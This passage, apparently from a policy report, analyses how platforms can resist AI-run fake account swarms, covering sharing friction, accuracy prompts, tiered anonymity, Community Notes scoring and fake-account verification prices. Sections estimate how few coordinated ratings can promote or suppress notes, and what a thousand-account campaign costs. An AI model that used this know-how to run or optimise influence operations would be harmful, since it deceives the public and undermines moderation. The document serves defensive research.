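*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* explains that prompting people to reflect helps because many who share a false story would doubt it if they stopped to think, but aren't thinking about accuracy when they share it. A prompt shouldn't affect people who already know the story is false and want to share it anyway. An operator who uses AI accounts to spread a false story is in much the same position, and prompting the accounts won't change what the operator wants.

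Waiting is also a minor problem for software. If a platform adds ten seconds to every share, someone who shares 20 posts a day loses more than three minutes and may well share fewer. An operator with 500 accounts that each share 20 posts a day faces nearly 28 hours of waiting in total, but the accounts can all wait at once, and tedium won't make the software share less.

Longer delays come in two forms. Chat services such as Discord and Twitch offer a slow mode, which makes each member wait between messages. A 30-second wait limits an account to 120 messages an hour, so slow mode is a rate limit and, like other rate limits, is weak against an operator with many accounts. The other form is a delay before a post appears, which Frischmann and Benesch (2023) give as a simple example of friction in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*. If a platform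 holds every post for ten minutes, an account can still post as much as before. The delay helps only if someone uses the time, for example if the author reconsiders or a moderator checks the post.

Delays and prompts protect a platform mainly by changing what people do with the material AI accounts post. A false story from an AI account does less harm if the people who see it don't pass it on. How well this works depends on how people respond to being interrupted.

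### Prompts before replying or sharing

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial on Twitter, reported in *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021). All three researchers worked for Twitter when they ran it. The trial covered 219,052 users who had written an English-language reply that Twitter's software judged likely to be offensive. For six weeks, half of them saw a prompt, up to twice a day, when they tried to send such a reply. The prompt showed them the text and let them send, edit or delete it.

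People sent 69% of these replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and edited 22%. In a sample of 100 edited replies, 37 had become less offensive, 60 were about as offensive as before, and three were worse. Some people had only put asterisks in a swear word. Over the six weeks, the group that saw prompts sent 5.8 offensive replies per person, 6.4% fewer than the other group's 6.2. The total number of replies did not change significantly, so the prompt didn't seem to discourage people from taking part.

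The prompt also had some effect on later behaviour. About 13% fewer people in the prompted group went on to write at least five replies that the software classified as offensive. Other users' answers to the prompted replies were also slightly less likely to be offensive (2.9%, compared with 3.1% in the other group).

This prompt requires software to judge what a reply says, but not who or what wrote it. Reviewers agreed that 95% of a sample of the replies the software flagged were toxic. Mistakes do little harm, because the author can still send the reply with one more click.

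The evidence for Twitter's prompt to read an article before sharing it is weaker because it consists of the company's own figures. In September 2020 Twitter said that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that 33% more people opened an article before sharing it, according to TechRadar's *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective*. These figures don't show whether people read the articles they opened or shared fewer false stories.

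On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter changed its retweet button to prompt users to add a comment, which would make the retweet a quote tweet. Twitter (2020) reported that retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets rose by 26%. Quote tweets had been much rarer before the change, so the two together fell by 20%. By these figures, the extra quote tweets replaced fewer than a tenth of the lost retweets, and 45% of the extra quote tweets contained only one word. Twitter restored the old button on 16 December.

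An independent study suggests that the change made sharing more of a nuisance without making people more careful. *Sharing News Left and Right* (Ershov and Morales, 2024) examined more than 160,000 tweets by US news outlets and found that retweets fell by over 15% on average. If people had been reflecting on accuracy, unreliable outlets should have lost more retweets than reliable ones, but they didn't.

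Retweets fell by about 20% for liberal outlets and only 5% for conservative ones. Ershov and Morales concluded that conservative users were more likely to ignore the prompt. Everyone got the new button at once, so the researchers had to compare tweets from before and after the change, and the approaching election may have affected the results. But they found a similar pattern among college football teams, with those from Republican counties losing fewer retweets than those from Democratic ones. A rule that applies equally to everyone can evidently still reduce one side's reach more than the other's.

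Twitter had more success with a warning that appeared when people tried to share tweets it had labelled as potentially misleading. The company credited this warning with a 29% fall in quote tweets of labelled posts, according to MPR News' *Twitter keeps some measures it says slowed election misinformation* (2020). But Twitter first had to decide which tweets to label, which takes time and invites accusations of bias.

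### Reminding people about accuracy

An accuracy prompt reminds people to consider whether news is true, for instance by asking them to rate an unrelated headline. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, combined 20 of their group's own survey experiments, with 26,863 participants in the United States. The prompts reduced people's stated intentions to share false headlines by 10% and had no significant effect on true ones. The prompts did not measurably help the third of participants who failed most of the attention checks.

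An independent replication was less encouraging. In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) repeated an experiment on COVID-19 headlines. They found no effect among the first 701 participants and a small effect after expanding the sample to 1,583.

The prompts reduced sharing most for headlines that people found implausible. This makes sense because thinking about accuracy helps only if something about the headline seems wrong. Prompts will therefore be least effective against convincing falsehoods, which AI can write easily.

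Asking people to explain themselves demands more thought. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments that the psychologist Lisa Fazio published in 2020. Asking participants to give reasons for thinking a headline accurate or inaccurate made them less willing to share the false ones. The experiments were run online but not on a working social network, where many users might type a single word, as they did in quote tweets. An AI account could write a thoughtful explanation almost instantly.

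People may behave differently when they know they are in a survey, so two field trials are more informative. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) describes the two trials, which put accuracy prompts in advertisements. Users could scroll past the ads, which didn't delay them, so the trials tested the effect of reflection almost on its own.

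Researchers at Meta ran the first trial on 33 million Facebook users. Those in the treatment group saw an average of 3.2 of the ads over three weeks. Among people who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the chance of sharing any in the hour after the first ad fell by 2.6%, or about six fewer people in every 10,000. The ads did not significantly reduce the sharing of other posts, but they had no detectable effect on the sharing of misinformation over the full three weeks.

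An academic team ran the other trial on 75,763 Twitter users and showed the treatment group about three ads a day for at least eight days. Among active users who had recently shared material from unreliable sources, the chance of sharing more of it fell by 3.7% to 6.3%. The effects in both trials were smaller than in the surveys. However, a prompt that people had to answer before sharing might work better than an ad.

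There seem to be no field trials of friction on this scale from 2025 or 2026. A recent test of an accuracy prompt, *Good news or bad news?*, had only 40 participants, all high school students. The closest large study, *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025), used ads to show 967,640 X users either a video about emotional manipulation or an unrelated one. It found no effect on what they shared. The video was meant to teach people to recognise such manipulation and didn't interrupt them, so the study doesn't test friction directly, but it does suggest that changing what people share is difficult.

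### Whether people get used to prompts

Prompts lose some of their effect with repetition. In the trial on offensive replies, people cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw the prompt, and a smaller share each time after that. Katsaros and colleagues suggest this was partly because people had begun to restrain themselves before the prompt appeared. They still recommend changing the wording and design of prompts from time to time.

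Accuracy prompts wear off differently, as people's attention moves on. In the surveys that Pennycook and Rand analysed, the effect lasted through a session of 20 to 30 headlines. On Facebook, about one ad a week was too little for a lasting change. The Twitter team used 50 different videos to keep people from ignoring them, and still found an effect after more than a week. A platform therefore has to remind people often enough to hold their attention, but not so often or so repetitively that they click without reading.

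### Friction in a simulated network

Jahn and colleagues simulated what occasional prompts might do to a whole network. Their model has 1,000 accounts, and each sees the 15 latest posts from the accounts it follows. Every post has one score for quality and another for how engaging it is, both between 0 and 1. The two scores are independent, and low ones are more common than high ones. Each time an account acts, the model applies these rules:

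1. Half the time, the account publishes a new post and meets no friction.
2. Otherwise it tries to share a post from its feed, and with probability *f* a prompt stops it.
3. If nothing stops it, it picks a post at random, with a preference for engaging ones.
4. If a prompt has stopped it on an earlier occasion, then with probability *ℓ* it applies what it learned and prefers posts of high quality instead.

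When accounts learned nothing, friction reduced sharing but didn't improve the average quality of posts, because it stopped good and bad ones alike. With friction (*f*) at 0.1 and learning (*ℓ*) at 0.5, average quality rose to about 0.41. With *ℓ* at 1, it rose to about 0.47, more than a third higher than without friction. Raising *f* above 0.1 didn't improve quality further.

So little friction is enough because accounts in the model never lose what they have learned. When *f* is 0.1, a prompt stops an account about once in every 20 actions, so more than 99% of accounts have seen one after 100 actions. Once prompted, accounts all choose by quality with the same probability *ℓ*, however long ago the prompt was. The Facebook trial suggests that real people forget, so a platform would probably need to prompt them more often than the model implies.

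The model also doesn't distinguish bots from people. Any account can produce low-quality posts, and all accounts are equally able to learn. But an operator's accounts would keep sharing whatever the operator wanted, and they could publish new posts without friction. The results are therefore best read as describing how people might respond.

Jahn and colleagues argue that prompts would also make fake accounts harder to run, and they propose short quizzes about a platform's rules. The quizzes might well teach people something, but AI could answer them easily, as it can many CAPTCHAs. The University of Copenhagen (2025) said in November that the researchers next planned to test the idea in real-world settings.

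### When a small reduction stops a cascade

As with forwarding limits, even a modest reduction in sharing can stop a post from spreading if each sharer then leads to fewer than one further sharer on average. If each sharer leads to an average of 1.1 others, 100 sharers lead to 110, who lead to 121, and the post keeps spreading. If a delay or prompt cuts sharing by 15%, the average falls to 1.1 × 0.85 = 0.935. Then 100 sharers lead to about 94, who lead to about 87, and the post eventually stops spreading. For a post that starts at 1.5, the same cut leaves an average of 1.275, so it keeps spreading. The table shows the number of new sharers in the tenth round, starting from 100.

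| Further sharers per sharer, before the cut | Without friction | With a 15% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 259 | 51 |
| 1.5 | 5,767 | 1,135 |

With friction, the more contagious post still reaches far fewer people by the tenth round. To stop its spread altogether, though, friction would have to cut sharing by more than a third, whereas Twitter's change to the retweet button cut it by 20%. Garland and colleagues conclude that prompts aimed at individuals work less reliably on a large scale than changes to how a network operates, such as WhatsApp's forwarding limits.

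The 15% in the example is close to the fall in news retweets that Ershov and Morales measured, but the prompt's direct effect on each person was probably smaller than that. Some of the missing retweets would have come from people who never saw a post because somebody else hadn't shared it.

An operator can also keep a cascade going when it would otherwise die out by continually adding shares. At an average of 0.935 further shares per share, each one that an AI account adds leads to about 14 more before the chain ends. AI accounts that ignore the prompt also weaken its effect. If they made up two fifths of all sharers, and each led to as many further shares as a person did, the overall cut would be 9% instead of 15%. The average would then be about 1, the level at which a cascade sustains itself.

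### What friction costs honest users and platforms

If a prompt takes four seconds each time someone shares a post, it takes up about two hours a year for a person who shares five posts a day. That is a small burden for one person, but across a million such users it would add up to more than 5,500 hours every day.

Prompts can also make some people give up. In 2016 Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, replaced a blank box for reporting suspicious people with a form that asked about details such as clothing and rejected descriptions that gave only race. The company reported that racial profiling fell by 75%, but the number of users who abandoned their reports rose by 50%, according to Garland and colleagues. Nextdoor never published its tests. Some of the abandoned reports were no doubt ones it wanted to prevent, but others may have been about real crimes.

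Delays do the most harm to urgent messages. A ten-minute delay on every post might have given the Associated Press time to stop the false report of explosions that hackers posted from its account in 2013. But if the report had still got through, the agency's denial would also have been delayed by ten minutes. The same delay could make a flood warning useless unless the platform had exempted the account that posted it.

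Friction can also cost the platform money, since most large social networks sell advertising and earn more when people are more active. Twitter's experiment with quote tweets reduced all sharing by a fifth, and Ershov and Morales found that it also reduced traffic from Twitter to news sites. The prompt before offensive replies was easier for the company to accept because it didn't reduce the total number of replies. Researchers interviewed by Glauser (2026) for *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* worried that platforms had lost interest in tools against misinformation, including accuracy prompts.

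Delays and prompts can increase the proportion of activity that comes from AI. Suppose people make 900 of every 1,000 shares on a platform and AI accounts make the other 100. If a prompt reduces people's sharing by 20% but doesn't affect the AI accounts, people make 720 shares and AI accounts still make 100, so the proportion from AI rises from 10% to about 12%.

The same problem affects steps that platforms add specifically to stop spam. Facebook once let users invite any number of people to a group with a single form, and share a post to many groups at once. After spammers abused these features, Facebook made users send invitations and posts one at a time. Sending 200 invitations that way is tedious enough to put off most people, but software can still do it easily.

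## Rules about conduct, reach and independent agreement

Friction such as delays and prompts does little to stop an operator from running 500 accounts, because software can wait or click through it. A platform can also try to make those accounts less useful by removing harmful posts regardless of who wrote them, setting stricter requirements for accounts with large audiences, or giving little weight to approval from accounts that always agree with one another.

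### Judging the post and not its author

Platforms already have rules against dangerous falsehoods, harassment and hate speech. In *Moderating Synthetic Content* (Philosophy & Technology, 2024), Fisher, Howard and Kira argue that platforms should improve and enforce those rules instead of writing new ones for AI.

They reject a ban on AI-generated content partly because platforms can't reliably recognise it. A ban would also have a downside, because people use AI to express their own ideas and to explain things such as policy documents, and others may want to see the results.

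They begin their case against special rules for AI content with a sentence advising people to eat at least one small rock a day. One user might invent it and another might copy it from a chatbot. Readers would see the same words and face the same risk, so a platform would have no reason to remove only the second post.

Special rules also tend to leave gaps. Meta's former rule against misleading AI-made videos covered videos of people saying words they had never said, but not videos of people doing things they had never done. Several platforms' rules apply only to fakes that mislead, yet a sexual deepfake harms the person in it even if everybody knows it is fake. A general rule against nonconsensual sexual images can cover both real and fake ones.

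Fisher and colleagues think platforms may treat bots and people differently in some ways. Bots have no right to free speech, so a platform needs less justification for removing their harmful posts. They also think a platform may reasonably ban bots altogether, since people have an interest in talking to other people. But a platform can act on either point only if it knows which accounts are bots.

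A more serious difficulty is that some harms arise only from many posts together. Suppose one operator runs 500 accounts, each claiming to belong to a local resident who opposes a new bus lane. Opposing a bus lane breaks no rule, so a moderator who reads one of the posts will see nothing wrong. The harm is the false appearance of consensus, which Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to create on a large scale.

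A reviewer of the article raised a related worry, that large amounts of AI content could distort people's view of the world even if each piece is harmless. Fisher and colleagues reply that human content can do the same. Someone who sees only videos of students protesting angrily will get the wrong idea of students, even if every video is authentic. They conclude that platforms plausibly have a duty to choose responsibly what they show people, whether humans or AI made it.

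This is a good defence of neutrality, but it leaves open what the platform should do about the 500 posts. The platform could come closer to an answer with a rule about conduct that forbids any operator to pose as several people, whether by hand or through AI. To enforce that rule, though, it would again have to find out which accounts share an operator.

### Duties that grow with an account's audience

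*Governments Should Mandate Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms to Counter Deepfakes* (Khachaturov, Schnyder and Mullins, 2025) proposes that an account's duties depend on how many people it reaches. A platform would calculate a reach score for each account from figures such as followers, shares and views, and use it to place the account in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Typical accounts | Duties |
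|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personal diaries, hobby groups | Ordinary rules only, and users may stay pseudonymous |
| 2 | Niche influencers, local news pages | Government ID, which the platform keeps private, and a short wait before posts appear |
| 3 | National media, celebrities | ID, plus independent fact-checking before the platform promotes a post |

The proposal is much milder than a law requiring everyone to identify themselves. South Korea had such a law until its Constitutional Court struck it down, and later research found no measurable reduction in online harm.

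Khachaturov and colleagues cite Reddit as evidence that their tiers could work, because its larger communities are more likely to require a minimum account age or karma score, or a moderator's approval. This shows that volunteers can run such checks. But the checks depend on the size of the community, not the reach of the account, so they apply even to members nobody follows. Reddit's example also doesn't show that identifying influential users reduces misinformation.

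The proposal is inconsistent about whether one viral post should move an account up a tier. In one place it moves the account up as soon as a single post crosses the threshold. In another it measures reach over a period such as three months, to avoid the effect of one viral post. A pseudonymous nurse with 40 followers might post that her hospital is hiding patients' deaths and get two million views. Over 90 days, that still averages about 22,000 views a day, so the longer period would keep her from moving up a tier only if the threshold were higher than that.

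If she crossed the threshold, the platform would restrict her posting until she uploaded her ID, just when people most wanted to hear more. In the third tier, outside fact-checkers would also have to review her next posts before they spread widely, and they would find it hard to confirm a hospital's secret.

Khachaturov and colleagues say their scheme protects whistleblowers because it demands ID only from accounts with a wide reach. But a whistleblower whose account reaches many people would have to give the platform her ID. The public would not learn her name, but her employer might seek a court order for it, and Khachaturov and colleagues want platforms to hold users' identities partly so that they can comply with such orders faster.

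A swarm of small accounts, by contrast, can stay below the threshold. Suppose the second tier starts at 100,000 views a month. An operator with 500 accounts that get 90,000 views each would get 45 million views in total without showing ID, while a local news page with 110,000 would have to show it. The platform could add up the reach of accounts with the same operator, but only if it knew which accounts those were. It could instead measure how widely a claim spreads across all accounts, but then a true story that many people repeat would look like a campaign.

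Khachaturov and colleagues also suggest letting users hide posts from the lowest tier. This would shrink the swarm's audience, but it would also shrink the audience of every ordinary person who writes under a pseudonym. The tiers would work better against an operator who builds up one very popular invented character, since somebody would have to show ID for it.

### How Community Notes scores agreement

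X launched Community Notes in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone if enough contributors "from different points of view" find it helpful. Meta has adopted the same basic method.

X originally counted votes. Until 28 February 2022 it showed a note if at least 84% of raters found it helpful, according to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. It then switched to a bridging algorithm, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. The algorithm counts a rating as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and predicts it as

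rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

- *μ* is the general tendency of all raters to find notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is compared with others.
- *f*ᵤ is the rater's position on a scale that the software works out from past ratings. In practice it mostly matches left and right in politics.
- *f*ₙ is the note's position on the same scale.
- *i*ₙ is the helpfulness that remains after the software has allowed for everything else.

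The software looks for the values that best fit all the ratings. A note appears publicly only if its *i*ₙ is at least 0.40, its *f*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

Suppose *μ* is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (*i*ᵤ = 0), and each has a position of either +1 or −1. Twenty people rate each of two notes.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at +1 who find it helpful | 18 of 18 | 8 of 10 |
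| Raters at −1 who find it helpful | 0 of 2 | 8 of 10 |
| Share of all raters | 90% | 80% |
| Result under the 84% rule | Shown | Not shown |
| Note's position, *f*ₙ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Helpfulness, *i*ₙ | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Result under the bridging algorithm | Not shown | Shown |

For note A, the formula has to give 1 for one side and 0 for the other, so 0.2 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1 and 0.2 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0. Solving these gives an *i*ₙ of 0.3 and an *f*ₙ of 0.5. For note B, both sides average 0.8, so *f*ₙ is 0 and *i*ₙ is 0.6.

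Suppose an operator adds 500 accounts at +1 that all call note A helpful. The share of votes calling the note helpful rises from 90% to 99.6%, but its *i*ₙ stays at 0.3, because the note's position already explains why that side likes it. The algorithm discounts correlated votes without having to know whether people or AI cast them. It also discounts the votes of honest people who think alike, so a note that matters greatly to one group may never appear if the other side dislikes it.

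A site like Digg could in principle rank links this way instead of counting votes, but it would need a lasting division among its users. People who review toasters, for example, may not have one.

### What the notes achieve, and how fast

Bertani and colleagues compared Community Notes in the months before and after its algorithm changed in 2022. After the change, contributors divided less neatly into two opposing camps (a score measuring this division fell from 0.74 to 0.65). But the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%, and fewer notes received a verdict. Ten outside evaluators rated the later notes higher on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. Other things on the platform also changed in those months, so the comparison can't prove that the algorithm was responsible.

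Evidence on whether notes reduce the spread of misinformation is mixed. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that one research team first found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61%, and later found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Both findings could be right if notes work well but arrive late. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, cites research showing that notes have usually appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. A note that appeared at that point and halved all later sharing would prevent only 10% of the total.

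Notes don't seem to make the users they correct post less misleading content afterward. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared users' posts in the four weeks before and after a note appeared, with matched posts as a control, and found no detectable reduction.

X published only about 11% of the notes that people and AI wrote between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256). One reason is that the algorithm lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it treats every note as if it had about nine extra ratings that contributed nothing, which multiplies *i*ₙ by *k*/(*k* + 9) for a note with *k* ratings. With 20 ratings, Note B's score of 0.6 falls to 0.41, just enough to appear. With only ten equally favourable ratings, it would fall to 0.32, and the note would need more ratings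 to appear.

Among older notes that would have qualified without this adjustment, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

### Notes written by AI

X has let outside developers run AI note writers since September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes shown each day had risen 86% by September 2026. A single AI writer that they built produced 52% of the notes X showed in June 2026. When it and someone else both proposed a note for the same post, it was first 60% of the time.

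People still decide which of these notes appear. Each AI writer has a daily quota that depends on its record. If its helpful verdicts exceed its unhelpful ones by 10% of its recent notes, it may submit 50 notes a day, and at 20% it may submit 500. X labels the notes as AI-written, so its rules for writing notes depend on whether the author is an AI, but it scores all notes the same way.

An independent test suggests that AI notes can be useful. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, on the right and in between all rated the AI notes higher on average. X still published only 13% of them, compared with 18% of the human notes.

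Timing probably explains much of that gap. The AI could respond to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes tended to come later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. Writing notes faster removes only part of the delay, because volunteers still have to rate each one.

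### When coordinated raters look independent

The algorithm infers a rater's position entirely from past ratings, so it can detect that two accounts have different records but not whether different people run them. If one operator had built up some accounts with histories like a left-wing user's and others with histories like a right-wing user's, their agreement on a note would look like agreement across the political divide. AI makes such histories easier to build, as it does with karma.

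A few accounts can be enough to change the result for one note. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a study by Stanford researchers and X's own team, estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-average scores over the threshold, and up to 32% of all notes below it. None of the notes with scores low enough to count as unhelpful could be pushed over the threshold with so few ratings. They estimated the cost at $30.50 a note, nearly all of it for keeping ten accounts with verified phone numbers at $3 a month each.

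Blocking a good note may be easier still. Under X's existing system, one established account could suppress 24% of the notes it targeted in Laprevotte's tests, while five could promote only 4%. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note sooner if its ratings are stronger on every measure than those of at least five notes X has already published. One account could then suppress only 6% of the notes it targeted, but five could promote 18%.

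Suppressing one side's notes in general takes many more raters. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated a system with 10,750 raters. Coordinated raters had to make up 5% to 19% of the total, or roughly 540 to 2,040 accounts, to block 90% of one side's helpful notes. The number depended on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate.

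These figures come from simulations and past data, and leave out some of X's defences. X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in similar ways, and can discard their ratings. X is therefore more likely to notice an operator who reuses ten accounts to save money. It also checks whether a note's score depends on its most active 0.1% of raters.

After the work by Selvam and colleagues, X added a check in which it asks randomly chosen contributors to rate a note. X holds the note back if the score from their ratings is very different from the score from all ratings. An operator can't choose which accounts X will ask. If X asked 1% of contributors, the operator would need about 1,000 accounts to get ten into the sample, which would raise the cost from $30.50 to about $3,000.

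The sample is only as independent as the contributors X draws it from. If one operator ran 5% of the accounts, it would control about one in 20 sampled raters. Limiting each verified person to one rating account would make it harder to reach that share, but the operator could still pay people to lend their identities.

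## What a well-funded operator has to pay

An operator with enough money can get past almost any rule described so far by opening more accounts, paying the fees or hiring people to lend their identities. Asking how much a given amount of influence costs is therefore more useful than asking whether an attack is possible. Resistance here means the least an operator would have to pay for, say, a million views from real people, or one misleading note shown to everyone on X.

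A rule can raise that price without making accounts more expensive, as X's check with randomly chosen raters does. Account prices are still the easiest part of the calculation to observe, because sellers of fake accounts advertise them openly.

### The Cambridge index

Most platforms send a new user a code by text message to check that the user has a working phone number. Vendors sell these verifications to anyone who wants accounts in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which records the daily price of a verification for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

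The researchers found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the top ten. Four of those ten supply the prices at any one time. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, software collects each vendor's prices and the number of verifications in stock, and the index gives more weight to prices at which more stock is available. The averages in the table cover the year to 27 July 2025 and come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

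| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and photo ID requirements. Elsewhere, prices can be very low, partly because a vendor can use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms and recover the card's cost many times over.

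An operator can save money by verifying several accounts with one SIM card, but a platform can reduce this saving by limiting how many accounts share a number. *Identity Amortization* (2026) gives an example using older published prices for Google accounts, when a verification cost 14 cents and a SIM card cost up to 42 cents. A 42-cent card that verifies four accounts costs 10.5 cents per account, which is less than buying each verification separately. If the platform allows only three accounts per number, the card costs 14 cents per account and saves nothing.

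A working account can cost more than the advertised price. The Cambridge team's attempts to verify fake US Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another. If both charged the US average of 26 cents and gave no refunds, a successful verification would cost $1.24 from the first and at most 29 cents from the second. Because the index weights prices by stock, a large supply of cheap verifications that often fail could make accounts look cheaper than they are.

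The team also examined prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The average price rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the team found no link between prices and elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Their explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator who wants to look local needs local numbers. On Facebook, an account can post about another country's election without most users noticing that it was registered elsewhere.

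Influence campaigns are a plausible cause of the increase, but fraudsters may also be busier before elections, or the supply of accounts may have fallen. The increase is too small to deter anyone. On WhatsApp, it would add about $150 to the cost of 1,000 accounts.

### What prices leave out

Prices and stock don't show how many accounts anyone bought or used. A vendor may list a million verifications and sell a thousand, and a platform may close some of the resulting accounts within minutes. Buyers also have different aims, since the index covers ride-hailing apps and fast-food brands, where a fake account has little obvious political use.

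States are even harder to see in this market. Dek told the university that they often use their own infrastructure, though the team suspects they contract some work out to smaller suppliers. A government that runs its own network of phone numbers doesn't pay the prices in the index, and its campaigns don't affect those prices.

Prices for fake engagement have a similar limitation. COTSI cites a 2022 study in which €10 bought 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. Each comment cost about five cents, 450 times as much as a view. But a fake view can raise the counter without anyone seeing it, so these prices measure influence only where the platform's ranking or its users treat the counts as genuine.

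### Laws on SIM cards

The United Kingdom has tried to make fake accounts more expensive by banning SIM farms, devices that can use five or more SIM cards at once or in turn. The Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026 according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), makes it an offence to possess or supply a SIM farm without a legitimate reason. The fine is unlimited in England and Wales and up to £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026) gives the police and the public guidance on legitimate uses.

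The ban was in force by 3 November, according to the fraud minister, Lord Hanson (quoted in Jackson, 2026, *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*). That day the mobile company VodafoneThree announced that its information had led to eight arrests and the recovery of more than a million stolen card details. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) quotes a National Crime Agency official who said that SIM farms let criminals "create huge numbers of fake online accounts". But the arrests concerned fraudulent text messages to the public, and they don't show that fake accounts have become scarcer.

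There seem to be no published figures on UK prices since the ban took effect only weeks ago. The Cambridge team has suggested tracking them with its index, which the UK Cabinet Office helped to fund. A fair test would compare UK prices with those in similar countries before and after the ban, since prices may change everywhere for other reasons.

After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers as of September 2025, but those operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. A national law can apparently remove one country's numbers from sale. Such a law will help most on services like WhatsApp, where users can see which country a number comes from. On other services, an operator can use numbers from whichever country is cheapest.

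The British ban may also not cover part of the market. Comms Council UK (2026) reported in January that Lord Hanson had resisted an amendment to the bill and called physical SIM farms the most immediate and proven risk. The government can extend the law's definitions later without a new act.

In July 2026 Ofcom, the UK telecoms regulator, told mobile networks to limit how many messages a pay-as-you-go SIM card can send, according to Mobile News' *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators*. The limit should hinder mass fraud by text, but it probably won't affect the price of fake accounts much, because verifying an account only requires a phone number that can receive a code.

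India limits the number of SIM cards per person instead. Networks must refuse a new connection to anyone who already has nine, or six in some regions, and were due to start checking this in real time by 30 November 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *New SIM Rules Take Effect Across India*. An operator who wanted 1,000 Indian numbers would need at least 112 people to register them. This limit is much weaker than one credential per person, but it applies to every platform that asks for an Indian number without the platforms having to do anything.

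### A thousand accounts for a year

Suppose an operator wants to keep 1,000 accounts active for a year, and the platform closes each one after 30 days. The operator has to buy about 12,200 accounts. Verifying them costs about $1,220 at the UK price of ten cents and about $60,000 at the Japanese price of $4.93.

The platform could charge more than this. An $8 monthly subscription for 1,000 accounts would cost the operator $96,000 a year. A $10 deposit on each account the operator opens during the year would cost about $122,000, assuming the platform keeps the deposit whenever it closes an account. If every account needs a personhood credential from a different person, the credentials would cost about $304,000 at a rental price of $25 each, the price Porcelli cited.

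These sums leave out staff, equipment and failed purchases. They also depend heavily on the 30 days, as the table shows.

| | Accounts last 3 days | Accounts last 30 days | Accounts last a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts needed | 121,700 | 12,200 | 1,000 |
| Verification at 10 cents | $12,200 | $1,220 | $100 |
| Verification at $4.93 | $600,000 | $60,000 | $4,930 |
| $8 subscription, paid a month at a time | $973,000 | $96,000 | $96,000 |
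| $10 deposit, lost when the account closes | $1.2 million | $122,000 | $10,000 |
| $25 credential, a new one for each account | $3 million | $304,000 | $25,000 |

Verification costs 49 times as much at the Japanese price as at the UK price. Closing accounts after three days instead of a year multiplies the costs of verification, deposits and credentials by about 122 each. The most important assumption is therefore how long an account lasts, which depends on how quickly the platform notices that the account has broken a rule.

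Platforms rarely publish how long fake accounts survive, and survival times may vary widely around the average. Reddit caught most of the University of Zurich's accounts within two weeks, but the rest kept commenting for months. A platform could shorten the average survival time by closing accounts on weaker evidence, but more honest users would then lose their accounts and deposits.

The operator's costs also depend on whether the platform keeps the deposits of banned accounts and stops their credentials from being reused. If the platform returned every deposit, the operator would need only $10,000 for deposits at any one time and would lose about $500 in interest over the year. If a credential could open a new account after a ban, the operator would need only 1,000 credentials, however quickly the platform closed accounts. In the three-day column, the cost of credentials would fall from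 $3 million to $25,000.

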